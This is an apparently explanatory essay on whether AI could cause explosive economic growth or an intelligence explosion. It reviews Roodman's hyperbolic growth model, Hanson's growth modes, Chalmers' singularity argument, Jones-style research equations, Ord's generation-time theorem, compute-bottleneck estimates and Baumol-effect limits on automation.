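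Roodman's basic equation makes the growth rate proportional to output raised to a power B. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if B is above zero, growth is singular, meaning that output reaches infinity in a finite time. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) estimates B at 0.55, which means that an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast. Roodman also added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention could change the whole later course of history.

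Roodman uses a small example to show why growth accelerates. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling labour, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation, the economy can invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output to 6 × 6, or 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. Standard textbook models produce steady growth, Roodman points out, because they assume that technology improves at a fixed rate no matter how much a society invests in it.

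The fitted model reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, with a 95% range of sixteen years either side. Under the model, the chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. No forecast about human affairs deserves that much confidence, and the figure is so extreme only because the calculation assumes the equation is correct. Different choices of data moved the median year to 2041 or 2060. When Roodman fitted the same model to population alone, the median was 2175. When he fitted it to income per person, which is closer to how people live, the model failed, and its typical simulated history had already reached infinity by 6600 BC.

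Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to data from before a given date and comparing its simulated paths with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least nine-tenths of the simulations, so growth during the industrial revolution was faster than earlier history suggested. Output at all four dates measured since 1990 was low relative to the simulations.

The projected date of the explosion has also moved later. Roodman's preferred series gave a median of 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019, a delay of 16 years after 19 more years of data. On the straight line Roodman drew through the data, the world economy would grow by about 8.5% in 2026, but it is growing by about 3%. The model could still be right about the direction, but growth would have to jump soon for 2047 to stay plausible.

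Roodman does not expect infinite output. New ideas take time to spread, the earth receives only so much energy, and in one of his simulations the booming economy uses up its natural resources and collapses. He takes the projection of infinite output as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could shoot up or crash, and he names AI as the most plausible cause of another explosion. That is a sensible reading, but the curve alone doesn't show that AI can restart a feedback loop that has been weakening for decades, so that claim needs a separate argument.

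### Growth in steps

The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a staircase. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, proposed that the economy grows at a steady percentage for a long time and then switches to a much faster mode. His preferred version has three modes:

| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
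| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

World output doubled about 240 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 150 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson added an earlier speedup of roughly 150-fold, from the growth of animal brains to human hunting. If the next speedup were as large as one of these three, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

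This conclusion rests on only three jumps, one of which compares brain size with economic output. It also depends on the method. A version that simply adds the modes together needs a fourth mode to fit the data, and gives a next doubling time of anywhere between 0.05 and 4 years. Growth has not followed the preferred version either. When Hanson wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years, and he expected the doubling time to keep falling towards 6.3 years. In Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

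Hanson estimated when the next growth mode would arrive by counting how many times output doubled during earlier modes. His preferred version gave 1976 or 1996. The simpler version gave 1963, 2032 or 2066, with an outlier of 2162 based on brain growth.

The estimated chance of a new growth mode starting in any one generation depends on whether time is counted in years or in doublings of output. Two revolutions in about 10,000 years, farming and industry, would put the chance at around 0.4% for a given twenty years. But Hanson's hunting and farming modes each lasted roughly eight doublings, and output now doubles about every twenty years, so counting in doublings makes the chance roughly one in eight. A larger economy produces more attempts at discovery, which is some reason to prefer the second estimate. However, the estimates differ thirtyfold, and there are too few cases to choose between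 them on evidence alone.

### How much anyone knows about ancient growth

All these models depend on estimates for periods with almost no recorded counts. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also examined newer archaeological estimates of population, based on radiocarbon dates, and found very little support for a long, smooth acceleration. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but this could have been a one-off change.

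The older population figures could quite possibly be wrong by enough to turn an apparent rise in growth into a fall. Widely used estimates put world population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, growth rose from about 0.04% a year before AD 1 to 0.06% afterwards. If the true figure for AD 1 was 255 million, one and a half times as high, growth instead slowed from about 0.04% to 0.03%.

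Replying to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too poor to use. But he argued that the better data since 1500 show continuous acceleration, and he thought a single accelerating curve explained this more simply than several separate modes, each with its own speed and starting date. Roodman, also replying to Garfinkel, said that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to output, and that a weaker link would still produce a singularity along a different curve. He was open to the idea that growth speeds up in episodes, and thought it quite possible that all the episodes are over. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, calls the old data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

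Christiano is right that poor data can't refute the smooth curve, but the claim that growth has been accelerating for ten thousand years needs evidence, and poor data can't provide it. Without the ancient figures, the only well-documented acceleration is the industrial revolution. That one case shows that growth can accelerate, but it isn't enough to predict when it will happen again.

### Two centuries of steady growth

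The best data come from the richest countries in modern times, and they show no acceleration. In a report on whether AI could cause explosive growth, Open Philanthropy estimates that income per person at the economic frontier has grown about 2% a year since 1900, and notes that if anything this growth has recently slowed. The economist Charles Jones has long stressed how steady it is. In the United States, by Roodman's figures, income per person has grown an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. American population growth meanwhile fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, so the economy as a whole has been growing more slowly.

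At 2% growth a year, incomes rise by about half in twenty years. Electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived while incomes were growing at about this rate, and none of them raised it for long. Perhaps each new technology only kept growth going as the gains from older ones ran out. If so, AI could be as important as electricity and still leave growth at 2%. Income statistics miss many improvements, such as penicillin, which nobody could buy at any price in 1900. But they missed many improvements in every decade, so this doesn't obviously hide a recent acceleration.

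Some economists think the usual picture of steady exponential growth is itself too generous. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, studied total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. He found that its growth is additive, or linear, and not exponential. If productivity stands at 100 and gains 2 a year, it grows by 2% now but by only 1.4% after twenty years. The size of the yearly gain did increase, around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so this too is a story of occasional steps. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested the idea further and found that professional forecasts also follow the additive pattern. (This Jones is Callum, not Charles.)

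Writers have fitted the same record with a curve that reaches infinity in 2047, a series of steps, and a series of nearly straight lines. Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each writer looks. Roodman reasonably argues that the last two centuries may be a pause in a longer acceleration, and that economists have no simple theory of why growth at the frontier has been so constant. But for a forecast about the next twenty years, two centuries of good data should count for more than guesses about ten thousand years, unless there is a specific reason to expect a break in the trend. AI may be such a reason, but the long record can't show that it is.

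### How much life has changed in twenty years before

Growth rates are a poor guide to how people live. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argued that daily life changed more between 1870 and 1970 than it has since. In 1870 most American homes had no running water, electricity or indoor toilet. People, usually women, carried in water and fuel and carried out the waste. Horses provided local transport, and infections killed many children. By 1970 nearly all of this had changed, and most of these changes could happen only once. In Gordon's account, progress since then has been concentrated in entertainment, communication and information.

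DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, agrees with the statistician Cosma Shalizi that the singularity has already happened, in the long nineteenth century. Although that change took several generations, he thinks people may never again see one so profound happen so quickly.

The table breaks the American record into spans of about twenty years. The figures are rounded from official statistics and surveys.

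| Span | Something that spread | Life expectancy at birth |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1920 | Registered cars: 8,000 to more than 8 million | 47 to 54 |
| 1920–1940 | Homes with electricity: about a third to nearly four-fifths | 54 to 63 |
| 1940–1960 | Homes with television: almost none to nearly nine in ten | 63 to 70 |
| 1980–2000 | Homes with internet access: none to about four in ten | 74 to 77 |
| 2004–2024 | Adults with smartphones: almost none to about nine in ten | 78 to 79 |

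New devices still spread at least as fast as they did a century ago, but gains in life expectancy have become much smaller. This is partly because doctors and public health workers had already prevented most childhood deaths, and preventing those deaths added the most years. Between 1920 and 1940, electric light became common in homes and life expectancy rose by nine years. Since 2004, phones have become a constant part of daily life, but homes work much as they did. Neither period meets the threshold for a transformation, because human minds and bodies stayed much the same.

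Gordon's case is stronger as history than as a forecast. Plumbing could arrive only once, but that doesn't show that nothing as important remains to be invented, and slowing ageing would surely be as important. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who discusses recent predictions of slow growth in *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (2017), is more hopeful than Gordon because new instruments keep making new science possible, as the microscope did for the study of disease.

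The fastest changes in a generation happened outside the United States. Between 1950 and 1970, income per person in Japan grew about fivefold and life expectancy rose from about 60 to 72. In China, the share of people in extreme poverty fell from about two-thirds in 1990 to about a tenth in 2010. Whole societies can therefore change quickly, but Japan and China were mostly adopting machines, medicines and methods that already existed elsewhere. For the richest countries to change at that speed, people or machines would have to invent new technologies as fast as Japan adopted existing ones.

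## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

Showing whether AI could restart a feedback loop that weakened when families became smaller requires a model of how AI would improve AI, because the long record of growth can't show this. Progress runs away only if each round of improvement brings a larger percentage gain than the last or takes less time. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists have tried to state that condition exactly.

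### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" set off an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the steps that this word skips. He distinguished three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

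1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so even if the argument is sound, superintelligence might not arrive by 2046. Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or by 2040.

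He gave two arguments for the first premise. First, if the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

Whether the second premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. People create human-level intelligence by having children, but nobody knows how to improve that method to produce geniuses. Copying a brain more exactly wouldn't make the copy cleverer than the original either. But programmers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. Companies now build AI mainly by machine learning, so this premise looks stronger than it did in 2010.

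The third premise describes Good's explosion. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 rounds. If the gains instead halve each round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

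Chalmers found the thesis plausible because small differences in human ability seem to make a large difference to what people design. He noted that Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This is weak evidence, since it picks out one of the most successful designers in history and leaves out everyone whose work Turing built on. His better point is that the thesis only has to hold for as many rounds of improvement as it takes to reach superintelligence.

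Whether an increase is proportionate also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have gained roughly the same number of rating points each year, which looks linear, but the same progress is exponential when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers therefore restated the argument without the word "intelligence". His version requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. If that link is weak, an AI could become superb at improving AI software without becoming much better at medicine or diplomacy, and the explosion would change daily life far less than Good expected.

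Of all the obstacles, Chalmers thought the most likely was that people, or the machines themselves, would choose not to build the next system.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had already modeled a related idea in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and machines as capable as human engineers take over the work of doubling it. After the first doubling, the machines think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next takes three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so computing speed in the model becomes infinite after four years.

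Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that it could happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa. The two reinforce each other. If each new machine is also 10% more intelligent, then in theory both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within the same four years.

Solomonoff's model assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of work as the one before. If the work increases, the outcome depends on whether the researchers speed up faster than the problems get harder. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of eight years. If each needs twice as much, every doubling takes two years and growth is only exponential. If each needs more than twice as much, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the machines keep getting faster.

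### The growth equation

Economists have a standard equation for this, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain how technology grows:

growth of A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The other two letters matter most:

- **λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort.** If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they repeat one another's work or wait for one another's results.
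- **β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.** If β is 0, they don't get harder at all. If it is 1, then each time A doubles, the same group of researchers achieves half the percentage growth it did before.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how this becomes a model of AI that improves AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power available for research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

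growth of A per year = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = k × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

The constant k combines δ and C^λ, on the assumption that computing power grows too slowly to matter. When A doubles, the larger AI workforce multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, and the harder problems divide it by 2^β. Growth runs away only if λ is greater than β, which makes r greater than 1. Solomonoff's series is the case where λ is 1 and β is 0, so r is 2.

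The table starts with A = 1 and k = 1 a year, and changes only r.

| Year | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

When the exponent r is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into exactly five years and the improvement becomes infinite. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, and the improvement after five years is 32-fold. The two columns are still close after one year. A 32-fold gain in five years is large, so a loop that fades isn't necessarily slow.

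Some of the original papers use r for the ratio λ/β instead of Ord's 1 + λ − β. Both cross 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, Ord's r is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5.

A measures efficiency here, so the equation describes growth in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". He thinks it may be a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, but the equation does not model that intelligence explosion.

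### Estimates of λ and β

AI does not yet do all AI research, so researchers estimate λ and β from human work. The most prominent recent analysis is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026). Its co-authors include Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who wrote a 2025 report on the same question, as well as senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper uses estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 for three subfields of AI research. The central estimates of the ratio λ/β run from 1.2 to 1.9, all high enough for runaway growth once AI does all the research. The 90% ranges are much wider (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last excludes values at which the loop would fade.

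Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with these values, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the last. Better software alone now doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months, so by their calculation progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. With the same numbers, though, A becomes infinite after about 19 months, so the forecast relies on the equation until two months before it must fail.

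The λ estimate of 1.40 is also suspicious. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but in Jones's model λ can't be greater than 1, because extra researchers get in one another's way. The most likely explanation is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so gains that came from chips were attributed to people. Chan and colleagues accept that this would push the estimates up.

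How much this matters depends on the correction. Lowering λ to 1 without changing β removes the acceleration, while lowering both in proportion only delays the tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about 23. Past growth rates give better evidence about the ratio of the two than about either number alone, which favours the second correction, but the ratio may also be too high.

Other errors could point the opposite way. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, such as better use of tools. They also treat a more capable system as equivalent to more researchers, although one brilliant researcher can sometimes do what any number of mediocre ones can't. Ho and Whitfill estimated the number of researchers by counting published authors, a rough measure that could bias the result in either direction.

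Sceptics often point out that chips, farming and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to keep up the same pace. This is good evidence that β is above zero. Studies of software, including Eth and Davidson's, also suggest that progress would not accelerate with a fixed number of researchers. But the objection is weaker against AI than against technologies such as wheat breeding, because better AI software produces more AI researchers. Whether AI progress accelerates therefore depends on whether β is greater than λ.

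These models assume that AI already does all of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain accelerating progress while humans still do much of the work. They multiply three quantities: the progress gained from a given increase in research effort, the research effort gained from more capable AI, and the AI capability gained from better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

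Cunningham and colleagues take the first quantity to be about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort going into them have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. To reach the threshold, the second quantity then has to be large enough that each extra point on the index makes research about 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%, based on a fourfold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported over a 16-point rise, though they think the staff probably overestimated the speed-up. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold speed-up over those 16 points.

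So the loop was probably not self-sustaining over that period, though they think it is getting stronger. The threshold is also uncertain. If the first quantity were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, 8% per point would be enough to sustain the loop. The two papers measure research effort differently, so this only indicates how sensitive the answer is to that quantity.

Full automation could also speed up progress greatly, even if the feedback loop then weakened. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could run the equivalent of about 20 million expert researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, then even with λ at only 0.5, progress would become a hundred times as fast before harder problems began to slow it, provided that nothing else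 was in short supply.

### Whether limited computing power stops the loop

Computing power is the resource most likely to run short. Automated researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. More efficient software can increase the number of these researchers but not the number of chips, so twenty million of them sharing the same machines might achieve little more than twenty thousand.

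Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when a shortage of computing power stops the loop of AI improving AI. This depends on how easily thought can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing power by choosing and designing their experiments better. If σ is below 1, extra researchers add less and less until only more computing power helps.

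| Value of σ | What a runaway needs, with computing power fixed |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ greater than β, as before |
| Exactly 1 | λ, reduced by computing power's share in research, greater than β |
| Below 1 | β below zero, so that ideas get easier to find as technology advances |

The last condition is very hard to meet. If it held, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. With σ below 1 and β about 1, efficiency would eventually grow only linearly.

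The condition in the middle row is also hard to meet. With Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β, computing power's share would have to be under about 28% for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests that computing power's share could be as high as two-thirds. On those figures, the loop would fade.

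Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the companies responded by using much more computing per researcher, that would suggest that computing can replace researchers. On this test σ was 2.58, so a runaway would be possible.

They then assumed that an experiment is informative only if it is nearly as large as the largest models, which had grown enormously. Counting these near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power gave a σ of −0.10. Values below zero are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

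Neither result deserves much confidence, partly because there were only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training its models. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, but the second test needs to measure how that number changes. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90% of research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

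The dispute is mainly about whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the full-scale result, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-scale test. The growing AI workforce would soon use up a fixed advantage of this kind, so AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, which is encouraging. But some of the most important advances help much more at large scale than at small scale, so small tests could have missed their value. One example is the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

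Cunningham and colleagues answer that last point by suggesting that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because companies kept buying more chips and had no reason to look for anything else. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would look for methods that make better use of the chips they had. This is possible, but nobody has tested it.

Even a severe shortage of computing power wouldn't stop progress in AI, but it would tie the pace to the supply of chips. The world's total AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and how long investors can keep paying for that growth depends on the wider economy.

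Any other part of the work that AI can't speed up would have a similar effect. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts the computing power needed for one of them by 99%, the total falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to cause "growth spurts", in which improvement accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can speed up the remaining part. Chan and colleagues report, however, that in a 2026 model by Davidson and three co-authors, an explosion is possible in principle despite such bottlenecks if automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

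Training data could also run short. Text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can make their own data by attempting problems and checking the answers. An AI that improves AI software can similarly check its work by measuring whether the new version runs better. In biology, checking an answer often requires a slow and costly experiment.

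### Why the length of each round matters

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain in efficiency immediately went back into research. In practice, AI improves in rounds, because developers must design, train and test a system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the *generation time* and shows that it determines whether growth can be singular.

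In the earlier example with r at 1.2, A reached infinity in five years. If improvements arrive only once every six months, ten rounds fit into those five years, and A grows from 1 to about 372. Growth is still super-exponential, since the gain per round rises from 50% in the first round to 137% in the last. But A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds can happen by any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

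Ord's theorem states what singular growth requires when improvement comes in rounds. Two conditions must both hold, and together they are sufficient:

- The generation times, added together for ever, have a finite total. Infinitely many rounds then fit into a finite time.
- The improvements, added together for ever, have no upper limit.

To meet the first condition, the rounds must shorten quickly enough. If they last 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total grows without limit. If they last 1 year, ¼, 1⁄9, 1⁄16 and so on, infinitely many rounds take only about 1.64 years. Moravec had found the same thing in a version of Solomonoff's model, where a singularity follows if the speed of successive machines rises with the square of the number of generations, but not if it rises only in proportion to that number. Solomonoff's own rounds of 2, 1 and ½ years meet the condition easily.

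The second condition is weak, because the improvements can shrink from round to round as long as their total has no limit. Exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. A system whose rounds shortened slightly too slowly would not reach a singularity, even if it improved by an enormous factor each round. If the rounds shortened slightly faster, a system that improved by less each time could reach one.

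Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some improvement loops are already fast. For example, an AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around it in seconds. But these loops change only a small part of the system and probably soon run out of improvements. Designing a better main training run takes months, and the run itself can last three months or more. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. AI could shorten all of these steps, but each probably has a minimum duration.

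He therefore expects an explosion, if there is one, to go through phases:

1. Human researchers drive progress, and capability grows exponentially at today's pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Improvements run out, and capability levels off.

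The third phase assumes that each round brings a similar percentage gain, which Ord finds plausible but can't prove. Progress might continue up to the limit of what any mind can work out, or it could plateau much sooner at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Nobody knows how far above human ability any of these limits lies, and that matters more for human life than whether the growth curve was ever singular.

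This result also makes an explosion hard to recognise from measurements. A growth rate that rises every month doesn't have to lead to a singularity, and a return above 1 over a few years doesn't prove that growth will run away, because the relationship can change later. Some measures can also become infinite without anything dramatic happening. For example, if an AI system's accuracy on a set of tasks rises to 100%, the average time between its mistakes on those tasks becomes infinite.

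Ord doesn't find this reassuring. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve of progress, each year would bring a decade of progress in AI, and people would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new system.

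## Economic models of how far and how fast automation spreads

Even if AI made AI research ten times as fast, most people's lives might change little unless the speed-up also reached farms, factories, hospitals and building sites. Economists disagree widely about whether it would. Some expect AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth over a decade, while others think the world economy could one day grow by 30% a year.

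The usual threshold for "explosive growth" is 30% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) applies this threshold to growth in world output above its previous peak, so that a recovery from a crash does not count. At 30% a year, output doubles about every 2.6 years and grows 190-fold in twenty years, compared with 1.8-fold at 3% a year.

### Workers that companies can build

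AI that could replace human labour would restore the old feedback loop between output, people and ideas, which broke when families became smaller. A company that wanted more workers could order chips instead of waiting twenty years for children to grow up, and those workers would produce the output that pays for more chips. Tom Davidson made this case in Open Philanthropy's 2021 report on explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu, of the research group Epoch AI, put it in a simple equation:

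Y = A × K^a

Y is output, A is technology and K is the stock of machines, which now includes AI workers. The exponent a measures how far output rises when the machines double. Economists often set it at 1, because a second copy of every factory, office and AI worker should produce as much as the first. Spending on research raises A. With λ for duplicated research effort and β for the growing difficulty of ideas, as in Jones's equation, growth runs away if

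a + λ/β > 1

For the American economy as a whole, λ/β is about 0.32, far below the 1.2 to 1.9 estimated for AI software. A feedback loop through research alone would therefore fade. But output can also go into building more machines, so runaway growth requires only that a exceed 0.68. Land and other inputs that nobody can build keep a below 1, but on these figures they could account for almost a third of production without preventing runaway growth. However, the equation assumes that extra machines can make up for scarce land on the same terms, no matter how scarce it becomes.

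Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could be explosive without any new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough. Using an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, they calculate that hardware to match it would cost about $15,000. At that price, a society that invested 20% of its output would grow by more than 30% a year. Western countries have invested about that much, and several East Asian countries have invested more.

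The required investment depends heavily on the price of an AI worker. By the same formula, a society would have to invest 46% of its output if each AI worker cost $50,000, and all of it if each cost $150,000. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by much more than a factor of ten, so the calculation shows that explosive growth is possible but not that it is likely. It also leaves out the cost of a body, which an AI would need to do physical work such as an electrician's. On the other hand, it assumes that chips never get cheaper, and falling chip prices would reduce the investment needed.

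Explosive growth could also be temporary. If automation raised output tenfold in eight years and then stopped raising it, growth would average 33% a year over that period, and people would still live in a transformed economy afterwards.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines several of these mechanisms in one simulation. Investment buys computing power, which is used to train AI that automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment, while adjustment costs slow the spending. Users can change the assumptions, which makes the model more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for settling when automation will happen.

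The people who developed these arguments are cautious about them. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth, and they report that Davidson gave explosive growth a 30% chance if AI became advanced enough. Both figures cover this whole century, so the chance by 2046 must be lower.

### The last slow step

Suppose a job takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 of those days' work 100 times faster. That work now takes less than a day, but the other ten days remain, so the job takes 10.9 days and goes about nine times as fast. Those ten days have gone from 10% of the total time to 92%, so making the AI faster still would hardly help. Even if it did its part instantly, the job would take ten days.

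The economist William Baumol described a similar effect on whole economies in the 1960s. A string quartet takes four players as many minutes to perform as it did in 1800, but musicians' pay has risen because they could otherwise leave for industries where productivity has grown. Live music has therefore become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Under this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, spending and workers shift towards industries where productivity grows slowly, which slows the growth of the whole economy.

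In a hypothetical economy, work is at first divided equally between two products, which people always consume in equal amounts. Productivity rises by 10% a year in one and 0.5% in the other. Total output at first grows by about 5% a year. After twenty years the fast-improving product needs only 14% of the work, and growth has fallen below 2%, although productivity in each industry is still rising as fast as before.

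Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, machines take over one task after another, but the tasks left to people can limit total output. This would explain how automation could continue for a century without raising the growth rate. The model also produces explosive growth if machines take over every task in both making goods and finding new ideas.

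The result depends on σ, which here measures how easily one task can substitute for another, as it did earlier for thought and experiments. If σ is below 1, every task is a weak link that can hold back the rest, since extra software, for example, can't replace a missing roof.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if AI did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by

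(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table applies this to software, which makes up about 2% of American output, and to all cognitive work a person could do remotely at a computer, which is assumed to make up a third.

| Value of σ | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

With a σ of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, unlimited thinking would make the economy 19% richer. But the calculation holds the output of all other tasks constant, so it assumes that people whose work AI takes over do no other work. If they moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of nearly 50% with today's machines, and more once firms had bought extra equipment. Retraining so many people would take years, but twenty years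 is long enough for much of it, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to an economy that has had time to adjust.

The history of computing gives some support to the idea that weak links limit productivity. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the economics editor Timothy Taylor, quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop machine has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. The productivity of people who use computers has not risen by anything close to that factor.

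### When the weak links disappear

Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as machines take over more and more tasks, including research. Better machines lead to more ideas, which lead to better machines, so growth accelerates. How soon anyone would notice the acceleration depends on how fast the machines improve.

If machines keep improving as fast as they have across American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This second simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, which didn't happen. If the acceleration began now instead, the 2040 and 2060 milestones would come several years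 later.

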